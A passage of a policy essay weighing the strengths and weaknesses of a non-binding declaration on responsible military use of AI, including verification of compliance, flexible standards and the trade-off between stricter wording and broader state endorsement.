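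Rapid technological change is also a reason to avoid numerical standards, but a weaker one for the Declaration than for a treaty. A numerical standard for image recognition that looked demanding in 2023 might be far too lenient now, but the endorsing states could have set one then and raised it later. Amending a treaty can take years of negotiation and ratification, whereas these states can revise a non-binding text whenever they agree to, and they have pledged to refine the measures.

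The main objection is that outsiders can't check compliance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) called the February 2023 version a positive signal but an inadequate response to the risks of lethal autonomous weapons, even though that version had the nuclear sentence and "effective steps". If almost nothing counts as a breach, other governments learn little from an endorsement about how a state's forces behave. A state that spends heavily on testing gets no more credit than one that spends nothing, and a rival has no reason to feel safer.

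The variety of systems justifies flexible standards, but it doesn't justify failing to specify who applies them. The drafters could have kept every "appropriate" and still called on each state to name the official who decides what is appropriate, have that official record the reasons for important decisions, and publish a description of the procedure. Those duties would work for both payroll software and missiles, without requiring a common threshold or revealing a weapon's weaknesses. A few states, especially those with small defense ministries, might not have endorsed a declaration that included them.

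Whether stricter wording would have been worth having fewer endorsing states depends on what the Declaration is for. American officials, quoted by Steene and Jenks, described it as the "beginning of a process" leading to strong international norms. Wide support for a loose text is a reasonable way to begin, as long as states tighten it later. If the aim is to reassure other militaries, the text can't do much until states tighten it, and their pledge to refine the measures has no deadline.
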